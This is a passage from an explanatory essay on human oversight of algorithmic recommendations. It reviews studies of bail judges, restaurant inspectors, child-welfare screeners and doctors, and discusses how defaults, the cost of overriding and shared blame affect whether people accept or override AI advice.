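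Other court studies are less favourable to the algorithms. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the evidence, including the first randomised trial of risk assessments in a working court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received the assessments followed them 70% of the time, but their error rates were not significantly different from those of judges who did not receive them. A separate comparison found that the tool made more mistakes than judges working alone, mainly because it recommended cash bail too often.

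Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also found little sign that judges rely too heavily on the tools. In one sentencing study, the influence of the recommendations shrank over time. An approver may copy whatever recommendation she sees, but most judges in this research did not. They often disagreed with the recommendation, and many of them did so in the wrong cases.

### Restaurant inspectors in Boston

In early 2016, Boston's inspections department tested two algorithms for predicting which restaurants would have health violations. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the pilot. One algorithm averaged each restaurant's past violations. The other used a more complex statistical model and added data from the review site Yelp.

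Inspectors first ranked restaurants in the order they planned to visit them. The department then gave each inspector a list that mixed these choices with the algorithms' top picks in random order, and asked them to work down it. It didn't tell inspectors that an algorithm had chosen some of the restaurants, so they probably didn't skip those restaurants out of dislike for algorithms.

The algorithms' picks were better than the inspectors'. Violations carried 1, 2 or 5 points, depending on severity. In an earlier draft, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022) reported an average of 6.8 points for restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly. Restaurants picked by either algorithm scored about 5 points more, equivalent to one additional violation of the most serious kind. The algorithm that used a simple average did about as well as the complex model, though the sample was too small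 to rule out a sizeable difference.

Yet the inspectors mostly stuck to their own choices. *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019) reported that inspectors visited 61% of the restaurants on their own lists and only 31% or 32% of those from the algorithms. Better predictions therefore did little to improve the department's decisions. Similarly, people in the belief experiment who had already committed themselves gave too little weight to the recommendation.

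Inspectors visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on the lists, which could bias the estimate of the algorithms' advantage. If they picked the algorithms' most obviously dirty suggestions and skipped the rest, the advantage would look larger than it is. Glaeser and colleagues found little evidence that this could explain all of it.

Kim and colleagues interviewed 55 inspection departments. Like Boston's, all of them left inspectors considerable authority over whom to visit, including the departments that had tried using data to set priorities.

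### When an override is right

A human approver is most useful when she knows something the system doesn't. The branch manager in the bakery case knew that a supermarket with its own bakery was about to open nearby, which no credit history would have shown. The best bail judges seem to have had the same kind of advantage. When Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges, the better ones gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and financial resources, none of which the algorithm used. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

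Extra information made the weaker judges' decisions worse. They were too wary of defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of risk. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a violent offence while awaiting trial. An approver who knows more than the system will improve on its recommendations only if she can tell which facts matter.

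The algorithm lacked some of this private information only because it was so simple. The written report described the charges and sometimes mentioned signs of mental illness or a threat to a victim, but the algorithm's score used none of this. A current AI system could read the whole report, so the judge's only advantage would be knowing things nobody had written down. There can't be many of those in a court where judges decide before they meet the defendant. A loan officer who has stood in the shop and watched the queue has more unwritten information to add.

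An override may also serve a goal that the system ignores. Boston's inspectors were supposed to limit their travel and catch up on overdue visits as well as find violations. Kim and colleagues found that the inspectors overrode the algorithms partly for such reasons but achieved little on those other goals. The algorithms also raised a question of fairness, because they picked more restaurants serving ethnic cuisines and fewer chains than the inspectors did, and some inspection departments are sensitive about such targeting. A count of violations would not distinguish an inspector who skipped a few of these restaurants to avoid singling out one community from one who ignored good advice.

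The bail study is less open to this objection, since the law gives judges a single goal. Angelova and colleagues also weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, in case judges were concentrating on the most harmful offences, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. About a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm did, but these tended to be the more accurate judges, so fairness does not justify the other judges' lower accuracy. Most managers have several goals, and nobody has told them how to weigh one against another, so it is harder to show that their overrides are mistakes.

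### Outcomes that nobody sees

It can be hard to know whether an override was right even when everyone agrees on the goal. If a judge detains a defendant, no one finds out whether he would have returned to court. If the branch manager refuses a loan that the system recommended, the bank never learns whether the bakery would have repaid it.

The missing outcomes can make an algorithm look better than it is. Suppose 100 defendants have the same low score and the algorithm recommends releasing them all. Judges release 80, of whom 12 (15%) commit misconduct. If the other 20 are no different, following the algorithm would also have produced a rate of 15%. But if the judges noticed something about those 20, and half of them would have committed misconduct, the rate would have been 22%. The court's records would be the same in both cases because they include outcomes only for the 80 defendants who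 were released.

The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly all defendants with low scores, and Angelova and colleagues used those cases to estimate what would have happened to the people whom stricter judges detained. If they had instead assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

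Few companies could repeat the exercise. A bank usually sends an application to the nearest branch, not to a random manager, and its managers may all refuse the same kinds of customer. The bank can count how often they override the recommendation, but it can't tell from the count whether the overrides helped.

Audits work better when somebody can look up the right answer, as with an expense claim or a figure in a report. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) proposes a rule for when such work no longer needs review. An organisation that can accept an error rate of *q* should first see about 3/*q* audits of that kind of task in a row without an error, which is 300 audits for a rate of 1%. A system that was wrong 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of passing them all.

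### Why leave the decision with someone less accurate?

The bail and inspection studies suggest that organisations would often do better to let the algorithm decide. But Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) argue in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* that a person who no longer decides may stop investigating. The organisation then loses what she would have learned in the cases the AI can't handle.

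Their model is a version of Aghion and Tirole's, with an AI system in place of the manager's own investigation, so *E* is now the probability that the AI knows the firm's best option. As before, that option is worth *B*, and the employee's favourite is worth a fraction α of that to the firm. She finds her favourite with probability *e*, which rises with her effort. Whoever has authority chooses if they know what they want, and otherwise accepts the other's proposal. If the employee has authority, the firm expects to get

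*e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB*.

If the AI has authority, it expects to get

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

For any level of employee effort, the firm does at least as well with the AI in charge, because the AI picks the option the firm prefers, whereas the employee picks her own favourite. But her effort depends on who is in charge. Under AI authority, her findings count only when the AI has no answer, so her reward for investigating is proportional to 1 − *E*, where *E* is the probability that the AI has one. Under her own authority, it is proportional to 1 − *E*β, where β is the value to her of the AI's choice as a fraction of the value of her own favourite. Since β is at most 1, she works at least as hard when the decision is hers, and harder whenever she prefers her own choice to the AI's.

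An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the AI knows the best option in half of all cases, α is 0.9, β is 0.5, and the cost of effort is such that *e* equals the reward for investigating. The employee then finds her favourite in 75% of cases if she has authority and in 50% if she doesn't. The firm gets 80% of the best possible result with the employee in charge and 72.5% with the AI in charge. If she worked just as hard without authority, the firm would get about 84% with the AI in charge, so in this example leaving her in charge is better only because she works harder.

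The advantage disappears as the AI improves. With these numbers, the firm should give the AI authority once it identifies the best option in more than seven cases out of eight. That threshold is lower if the employee is nearly as happy with the AI's choice as with her own. With β at 0.9, she has so little reason to compete with the AI that the firm does slightly better putting the AI in charge even when it identifies the best option only half the time.

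Athey and colleagues also conclude that, because a better AI discourages effort, a firm may sometimes prefer a less reliable one, or one whose choices its employees dislike. In the example, the firm would get 90% of the best result without AI, so the system does harm unless it identifies the right answer in at least about eight cases out of nine. That threshold is so high because the example makes the unusually generous assumption that the employee finds her favourite option every time she works alone. A busy branch manager doesn't, so even a mediocre system could help her.

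Some evidence suggests that better AI can make people careless. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by Dell'Acqua, reports an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 résumés, some with algorithmic recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters given better recommendations judged the applicants less accurately than those given worse ones. The experiment predates current systems, and an AI accurate enough to need no help from the recruiter would avoid the problem.

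The argument for human authority also assumes that effort leads to knowledge. It apparently did for the best bail judges. Most of the others also had full authority and extra information, but the defendants they released committed more misconduct than those the algorithm would have released. Leaving such a judge in charge preserves her effort without benefiting the court.

The approver also needs real authority. In the layered chain, the branch manager can refuse the recommended loan, but the credit committee will see the same recommendation and may wonder why she departed from it. If she expects the committee to follow the system whatever she finds, she has little reason to visit the bakery. The bank would then be paying for her approval without getting the investigation meant to justify it.

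## What happens to escalation when the recommendation is the default?

In a layered chain, people must approve a recommendation before it takes effect. Some organisations go further and make it the default, so it takes effect unless someone acts to change it. This changes why workers escalate cases to a manager. In Garicano's account of hierarchies, a worker escalates a case because she can't solve it. With a default, every case comes with an answer, and she needs to escalate only if she thinks that answer is wrong.

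Suppose a loan officer handles 100 applications and sends the 20 he finds too hard to decide to the branch manager. Then the bank makes the AI recommendation the default, and he escalates only the cases where he disagrees with it. In 15 of the hard cases he has no firm opinion, so he lets the recommendation stand. He disagrees with it in the other five and in six of the easy cases. The branch manager now receives 11 cases instead of 20, and only five of them are hard.

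Nobody at the bank has decided the other 15 hard cases. If the system handles them at least as well as the branch manager would, the bank has saved her time and lost nothing. If it handles them worse, the bank may be slow to notice, because a fall in escalations looks like an improvement.

### The cost of disagreeing

Following a default usually takes no effort, while departing from it may mean filling in a form or persuading a supervisor. A simple model shows what this does to overrides. Let *q* be the probability, as the worker sees it, that the recommendation is wrong. A wrong decision costs her *L*, whichever way it is wrong, and overriding costs her *c*. If there are only two options, her expected loss is *qL* when she follows the recommendation and (1 − *q*)*L* + *c* when she overrides it. She does better to override only if

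*q* > ½ + *c*/(2*L*).

If overriding has no downside for a manager, she should do it whenever the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If the downside is a fifth as bad for her as a mistake, she should override only when she is at least 60% sure the recommendation is wrong. If it is as bad as a mistake, she should never override.

*L* is the worker's own loss, which may be much smaller than the organisation's. A salaried loan officer may lose very little when a $60,000 loan goes bad, so he might accept a recommendation he thinks is probably wrong to avoid filling in a twenty-minute form.

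A higher threshold can also help. Most of the bail judges' overrides made results worse, so discouraging the overrides they were least sure about might have improved the court's results. That would work only if judges tended to be more accurate when they were more confident.

The bank could remove the imbalance by asking the officer for a written reason whichever way he decides. Both choices would then involve the same extra work, so it would no longer influence his decision, but it would take staff time in every case.

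### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The best-documented default of this kind is in child protection. In Allegheny County, the area around Pittsburgh, people call a hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect. State law requires the county to investigate the most serious reports, but the county can choose whether to investigate the others, such as those about neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. A call screener gathers the facts, and a supervisor decides whether to "screen in" the report, or send it for investigation.

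Since August 2016, staff have also had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that uses the county's records about the family to produce a score from 1 to 20. The score reflects how likely a court is to remove a child from the home within two years, and the county's rules turn that prediction into a recommendation.

Under the original rules, a removal score of 18 or more put a "mandatory screen-in" flag on the report, but a supervisor could override it if she documented her reasons. By April 2024, when the Allegheny County Department of Human Services described the system in a review of research, the system had two defaults. A score of 18 to 20 triggers a high-risk protocol if any child in the household is under 16, and the software sets the decision to "investigate". A score of 1 to 12 triggers a low-risk protocol if all the children are at least seven, and the software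 sets the decision to "dismiss". In both cases, the screener sees the name of the protocol instead of the score. All other reports have a score but no default. Supervisors can override either protocol and, according to the department, "do so regularly".

Before 2016, the county's screeners mainly collected information for the supervisor. When the county introduced the tool, it also asked them to recommend a decision, so the supervisor now receives one recommendation from the screener and another from the system. If the two conflict in a flagged case, the system's recommendation stands unless she acts.

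Supervisors often overrode the default. The department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives a concurrence rate of 61% for automatic screen-ins between December 2016 and November 2018, so staff departed from nearly four in ten. Other counts of overrides are lower. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that supervisors screened out 21% of the children with a mandatory flag. Part of the difference may come from counting children instead of reports, and from how each count treated cases that staff neither investigated nor dismissed straight away. Even on the lowest figure, supervisors overrode a fifth of the defaults, so their approval was more than a formality.

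The default's effect on their decisions is less clear. Before the tool arrived, staff investigated 58% of the reports it would have flagged, and afterwards they investigated 71% of such reports. The share of all reports investigated stayed at around 45%, probably because the county investigates as many reports as it has staff for. Investigating more high-scoring families therefore meant investigating fewer of the others.

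A later version of the tool had a similar effect. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) compared about 20,000 children reported between October 2019 and March 2021 with about 31,000 reported before the county had any tool. The probability of an investigation rose by about 2 percentage points, and most of the increase came from children under the high-risk protocol. But Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn that nobody can fully separate the tool's effect from the effects of the pandemic and the county's other policy changes.

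### When the score was wrong

A software fault gives better evidence of whether staff simply accepted the tool's scores. For more than a year after the launch, the system sometimes misread items in a family's records as zeros and displayed the wrong score, though most of the errors were small. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the corrected scores to examine how staff had handled cases where the displayed score was wrong.

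The screeners' and supervisors' decisions matched the correct score, which they had never seen, better than the displayed score. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. The investigators who then visited the families did not see the score either. They opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest, so the screeners and supervisors had evidently noticed real differences between the families.

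Staff were less successful with false alarms. They investigated 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those flagged by mistake. In a later, fuller version of the study, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova counted only 41 mistaken flags, so the difference amounts to about four cases. They also compared mistakenly flagged reports with similar unflagged reports, allowing for the screener, the month and the type of allegation. The mistaken flag appeared to make an investigation more likely, and investigators less often found that these families needed help. The increase in investigations had a p-value of 0.02, which did not meet the study's 1% threshold, so it is only weak evidence that the flag influenced staff.

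Staff investigated reports that should have had a flag at about the same rate whether or not it appeared. The extra steps needed to disagree with a flag could explain why missing flags and wrong flags had different effects. At the time, the county had a default only for high scores. A screener worried about a family with a misleadingly low score could recommend an investigation in the ordinary way, but she could not leave a wrongly flagged family alone unless her supervisor overrode the flag and wrote down why.

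The fault did not affect families at random, which complicates the comparison. Families whose scores came out too low may have been in more obvious trouble than other families with the same correct score. If so, staff were responding to what they heard on the phone and did not need to detect an error in the tool.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons why staff did so well. Staff could still consult information from the call and the county's database, which showed the family's history correctly even when the tool had misread it. They had also learned to judge reports before the tool existed. People hired since 2016 have not had that experience, and the study can't show whether they would catch as many errors.

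### Overrides and racial disparities

Following the score in every case would have widened the racial gap in investigations. Cheng and colleagues calculated that if the county had investigated every child with a score of 15 or more and nobody else between August 2016 and May 2018, it would have investigated 71% of the Black children and 51% of the white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. It actually investigated 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points. The county never proposed to let the tool decide alone, and a cut-off of 15 produces one of the larger gaps, but the other cut-offs would also have produced larger gaps than staff decisions did.

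In 2021 Cheng and colleagues interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. Five of the screeners said they considered a family's race to allow for bias in who gets reported, while other staff narrowed the racial gap without meaning to. Most of the 13 thought the tool scored families with long records of public services too high and families who could pay for private help too low. They also knew things the score left out, including the allegation itself. In one case that Cheng and colleagues observed, a judge had asked the county to look into the family of a boy who was already in custody. The family scored 20. The screener wanted to dismiss the report because an investigation could not help a child who was no longer at home.

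The tool was better than the staff at predicting the outcomes it was built to predict. But staff were also trying to judge whether a child was in danger now and whether a visit would help, so the tool's better predictions don't show who made the better decisions.

The racial gap changed little from the years before the tool. Cheng and colleagues put it at 11 points before the tool, and Fogliato and colleagues found 9 points both before and after. The county's review cites a more favourable study by Rittenhouse and colleagues, in which the gap among the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 points to 1.8.

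These results are compatible. If staff follow a default for high scores more consistently, race makes less difference to how they treat two families who both score 19. But a larger share of Black children than white children receive high scores, so following the tool more closely also leads to more investigations of Black families. A county that wants to limit overrides has to decide whether it cares more about the racial gap between families with the same score or the gap in overall investigation rates.

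### A score without a default

Another county, in the western United States, introduced a similar score in December 2021 but attached no default to it. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied the results in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*. Vaithianathan also helped develop the Allegheny tool. A facilitator and up to three caseworkers met for an hour to review up to four reports. The facilitator could look up the score, which came with a colour from green to red. Managers told the teams to treat it as extra information and otherwise deliberate as before. Because of a technical limitation, the software could show the score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones.

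The score made little difference. Teams that had it investigated somewhat fewer low-risk families and sent more cases to a less intrusive assessment, but they were no more likely to investigate high-risk families. The effects faded over time, even though facilitators seem to have consulted the score more often.

Even these small effects are uncertain. The abstract describes a comparison of how morning and afternoon decisions changed when the tool arrived, but according to the discussion section, unreliable timestamps made such a comparison impossible. The study therefore can't show that the two sessions were alike beforehand. After the tool arrived, morning teams screened in 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, with the same average risk score. This gap is hard to reconcile with the finding that the score slightly reduced investigations.

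Haim and Vaithianathan also checked whether the colours worked as unofficial recommendations. Families just inside the red category were more likely to be investigated than those at the top of orange. Most of the other boundaries made no difference, and at the lowest one the investigation rate unexpectedly fell, so the result for red could be chance.

They suggest that agencies consider a rule much like Allegheny's, under which teams would investigate high-risk reports unless they gave reasons for an override. Their study gives some reason to think that a score with no rule attached will have little effect, but it did not test whether adding the rule would improve decisions.

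### When a nurse has to deliver the recommendation

At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, staff had to pass a recommendation up the hierarchy before it could have any effect. In late 2018 the hospital introduced Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system that estimates which emergency patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs rapid treatment. A nurse on the rapid response team monitored the results on a tablet and looked at the patient's chart. If the risk was high, she phoned the emergency physician, who decided whether to begin treatment.

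In *Repairing Innovation*, an ethnography based on observation and interviews, Elish and Watkins (2020) found that the calls ran against the usual order of authority, because a nurse elsewhere in the hospital who had not examined the patient was telling a physician about the physician's own case. The nurses had to work out how to make such a call acceptable, for instance by preparing to justify the alert from the patient's chart. Elish and Watkins argue that the system depended on this effort, which an organisation can easily overlook when it plans for new technology.

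In *The Human Body Is a Black Box*, Sendak, Elish and colleagues (2020), some of whom had built the system, describe respect for professional discretion as one of its design principles. A physician could turn down a recommendation without filling in a form or asking a superior. But the nurse had to risk annoying a doctor every time she passed a recommendation on. If she decided that a doubtful alert wasn't worth the call, the patient's treatment would continue as before. A hospital that counted only the recommendations physicians rejected would miss those that never reached them.

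### Which rules changed what people did?

Allegheny allowed only supervisors to override a flag, and they still did so freely. One reason may be that a supervisor already decided every report, so an override added no extra level of review. The same rule could have a much larger effect in a bank where loan officers settle most applications alone, because an officer who disagreed with the system would have to take the case to a supervisor who would otherwise never have seen it.

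The duty to give reasons probably had some effect, though the evidence is thin. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) drew on about 37 hours of observing and interviewing Allegheny's staff, and found that pressure from the organisation was one influence on their reliance on the tool. According to the county's summary of that study, some screeners were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with a score, which fits the hint from the 41 mistaken flags. The western county asked for no reasons and saw little change, but it also decided reports in teams, so comparing the two counties can't isolate the effect of the rule. Fear of blame may also discourage overrides, regardless of the paperwork required.

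Allegheny also gave supervisors options when they were unsure, which a default alone does not do. A supervisor who can't decide may send the report back for more facts or order a home visit before choosing. In the tool's first years, about 10% of reports went to the unit that makes these visits, mostly because a child was under four. Staff wanted more information in 16% of these referrals, or fewer than 2% of all reports. Cheng and colleagues saw much more consultation that no rule required, with screeners and supervisors discussing uncertain cases across their cubicles. Staff who worked apart would have fewer chances to do this.

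Some of these decisions can be checked using the county's records. Supervisors have to document why they override a flag, and investigators never see the score, so their findings are a reasonably independent test of whether a family needed help. The records are less useful for finding people who disagreed and kept quiet. Cheng and colleagues say screeners make their recommendation before they run the tool, while Kawakami and colleagues, who observed the same office, say screeners use the score to make it. The order matters because only a recommendation recorded beforehand would show that a screener had wanted to leave a family alone and then let the default stand.

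## Who is blamed when an approved recommendation proves wrong?

Suppose the bank lends the bakery $60,000, as the AI system recommended, and the bakery stops making payments after ten months. The loan officer wrote the file, the branch manager and the credit committee approved it, and somebody at head office chose how much risk the system should accept. Any of them may have contributed to the loss, though a rise in flour prices may have contributed more. The branch manager may have to explain the loss to an auditor, while the loan officer loses his bonus.

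People distinguish between causing an outcome, having to answer for it and being penalised for it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 160 people judged the roles of a person, an AI system and the system's developer in an outcome. Participants thought the outcome would have been less likely without the AI system than without the person or the developer, but on average they blamed the system least and the developer most.

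People may also hold an adviser more responsible without reducing the punishment for the person who followed the advice. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged people who had followed selfish advice. They shifted about two points more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI system, but they did not punish the person who followed human advice any less.

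### Many hands and crumple zones

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say, even in principle, who is morally responsible for the results. Blaming whoever is in charge may punish someone who knew nothing about the matter, and blaming everyone equally is too easy on the people who did most. Thompson preferred to judge each official by whether that person's acts or omissions contributed to the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them.

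When a recommendation passes through several layers of approval, everyone involved has an excuse of this kind. The branch manager can say that she couldn't see how the system arrived at $60,000, and the committee can say that two people who knew the bakery had already agreed. The system also contributed to the decision, but it can't be penalized the way an employee can, such as by losing a bonus.

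Blame can also fall too heavily on one person. Madeleine Clare Elish, who co-wrote the Sepsis Watch ethnography, called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's analogy, the person closest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, even if they had little control over it, and this protects the system and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators, although a light on their control panel had led them to believe that a stuck-open valve was closed.

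A branch manager with six minutes for each file could easily end up in the same position. Her signature identifies her and shows that she could have refused. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, also raise the possibility that she is actually less responsible. Organisations put people in charge of AI partly so that somebody is responsible when it fails, but a wrong recommendation might weaken that responsibility.

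An approver has a reason to follow the system if she expects to share the blame with it, but to use her own judgement if she expects to take all the blame for its mistakes.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

The best evidence on how approvers respond comes from a natural experiment with bail judges. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a change in Kentucky law that gave judges a recommendation without changing the prediction behind it.

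Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court officer phoned a judge, who took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to put up money to get out. The officer could mention the defendant's risk level, which came from a 12-question checklist. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the scoring. Committing a new offence while another case was pending added seven points, for example, and a previous conviction for a violent crime added one. A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, but judges heard only the level and not the points behind it.

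From June 2011, the law recommended "lenient bail", meaning release without having to post money, for everyone at low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough. About 90% of cases qualified for lenient bail under the law, but before then judges had granted it in only about a third.

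Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. After the law took effect, the rate of lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, an increase of about half over the initial 31%.

To isolate the effect of the recommendation, she compared defendants on either side of the cut-off. Under the new law, those with 13 points were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those with 14. The gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, because judges had always been told that the first group was "moderate" risk and the second "high", and more of the high-risk group had a felony conviction. That leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, an increase of about 40% over the 16% of defendants with 14 points who got lenient bail.

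The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Some of the increase might therefore come from judges who had previously ignored it. Albright estimated how common this was from the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the risk level changes but the recommendation doesn't. Crossing that boundary changed the rate of lenient bail by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 afterwards, which suggests that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, Albright estimated that the recommendation itself had an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, an increase of 30% to 40% for these marginal cases.

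She also looked at people accused of minor offences who had no points. Any judge could see that they were low risk, so judges learned almost nothing from hearing the level. The rate of lenient bail for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

The main weakness is that Albright had less than three months of data from before the law, because Kentucky had changed its scoring in March 2011. Her estimate of the earlier gap at the cut-off is therefore imprecise. The law also changed other things, including whom the police could arrest, though she excluded the offences affected by the change in arrest rules.

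### Did the recommendation give judges cover?

Albright argues that the recommendation let judges share the blame for lenient decisions with the legislature. Without it, judges have more to fear from leniency than from detention, because everyone can see a bad release but a needless detention stays hidden.

In Albright's model, a judge requires money bail when the expected cost to her of releasing the defendant exceeds the expected cost of detaining him. If money bail has a 50% chance of keeping him in jail, and a release that goes wrong costs her five times as much as a detention, she will require it from anyone with more than a 10% chance of misconduct. If the recommendation removes a third of the blame for a bad release, her threshold rises to 15%, and defendants whose risk is between 10% and 15% now get lenient bail. A recommendation that only repeated the prediction would have given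 judges who already knew it no reason to change their decisions.

Albright also cites anecdotes. Judges in New York often said they had released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a defendant released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and a prosecutor faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail was out of line with the risk assessment.

Protection from blame would also help explain why BancaMia's committees decided more cases themselves once they had a score to cite. Angelova and colleagues found that judges more often followed recommendations to detain defendants in the period just before an election, when they could lose their jobs if blamed. This fits the same explanation, but the judges may simply have wanted to look tough on crime.

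Nobody measured blame in Kentucky, however, and the judges' behaviour has other possible explanations. They may have thought that the legislature was entitled to set bail policy and that they should respect it. They may also have learned something from the recommendation. The label "moderate" ranked a defendant against others but didn't show how likely he was to offend, so a judge who had taken it to mean "dangerous" might have changed her mind when she saw the recommendation. The duty to give a reason may also have discouraged some overrides, though it took little effort, since a judge could meet it by saying two words on the phone.

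A judge might worry about going against a recommendation even if no one else would blame her. In McLaughlin and Spiess's *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), a decision-maker suffers an extra loss if she takes a risk against the algorithm's advice and it turns out badly. That loss could be blame, or it could be regret if she treats the recommendation as a reference point and minds losses more than gains. In another version of her abstract, Albright says only that the recommendations seem to have changed "the cost of certain decisions", which would include regret as well as liability.

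If the explanation is that following a recommendation protects people from blame, that protection may still be weaker in a company. A Kentucky judge could point to a law passed by elected politicians. If a branch manager says head office told her to use the system, head office can reply that she was free to reject its recommendation.

### How cover changes an approver's decisions

Suppose a branch manager disagrees with the system about how much to lend in 100 files. The system's amount would prove wrong in 20 of them and hers in 15. (More than one amount can be acceptable, so both can be right about the same file.) The bank would do better if she overrode the system every time. But suppose she is blamed half as much for an error if she was following the system. She would then get as much blame for following it every time as for 10 errors of her own, compared with 15 if she always overrode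 it, so she approves all 100 recommendations.

Let *s* be the chance that the system is wrong, *h* the chance that she is wrong if she departs from it, and *k* the blame for an error made while following the system, as a fraction of the blame for one made against it. If she cares only about protecting herself, she overrides when

*h* < *ks*.

With *s* at 20% and *k* at one half, overriding the recommendation is safer for her only if her own chance of error is below 10%. If it is between 10% and 20%, she could improve the decision by overriding, but she is safer accepting the recommendation.

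For a yes-or-no decision, one of the two answers is right, so *h* is 1 − *s*. With the same *k*, she overrides only if she is more than two-thirds sure that the recommendation is wrong. If the blame were equal, she would override if she were more than half sure.

A moral crumple zone could have the opposite effect. If her superiors think she should have caught the system's mistakes and blame her more for those than for her own, *k* is above 1. At 1.5, she would override whenever her own chance of error was below 30%, even though the system is wrong only 20% of the time. The bank gets the best decisions when *k* is 1, meaning her superiors blame her equally for an error whether or not she followed the system.

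### What happens to doctors who disagree with AI?

Most experiments that compare following AI with overriding it concern doctors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. In one scenario, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the scenario didn't mention AI, compared with 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleeding and nearly 75% when the system had found it.

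If those percentages are a fair measure of blame, *k* is about two-thirds. With a system that is wrong 20% of the time, a radiologist who wanted only to protect herself would override it when her own chance of error was below about 13%. Most of the difference in blame comes from the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. Compared with having no AI, disagreeing with it raised the share who sided with the patient by almost 19 points, while agreeing lowered that share by about 6.

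Jurors may have had good reason to blame the radiologist more when the AI system found the bleeding, because it must then have been visible on the scan, which makes the radiologist's mistake look more careless. In the version where both missed the bleeding, the share of jurors who sided with the patient fell from a half to a third once they learned how often the system wrongly cleared a scan.

Blame also depended on how the radiologist worked with the system. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports a later experiment in which the AI system flagged the bleeding and the radiologist still missed it. She was considered at fault by 75% of jurors when she had read the scan only once, after seeing the system's result, compared with 53% when she had read it both before and after. According to Penn State, the researchers did not look into why. Jurors may see two readings as more careful,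 and a bank might protect its managers in the same way by having them record their own view before seeing the recommendation, though checking would take longer.

Another pair of experiments varied the recommendation and the doctor's choice independently. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), an AI system recommends either the standard dose of a cancer drug or five times that dose. The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient comes to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on doctors as expert witnesses. The table gives the average ratings,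 and higher numbers mean less blame.

| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In 2020, a doctor whose choice matched the AI recommendation scored 1.2 points higher, whichever dose she gave. By 2023 the advantage among Americans was only 0.4 points, perhaps because attitudes to AI had changed or the samples differed. German adults gave a doctor hardly any credit for following AI advice to use the unusual dose. German doctors gave her more, though only 248 of them took part. These results support the idea that following AI advice provides cover, but the effect seems modest and seems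 to vary with the audience. The advantage could also reflect a penalty for disagreeing with the AI, since every version of the scenario included an AI system.

### Sharing the blame with AI or with a colleague

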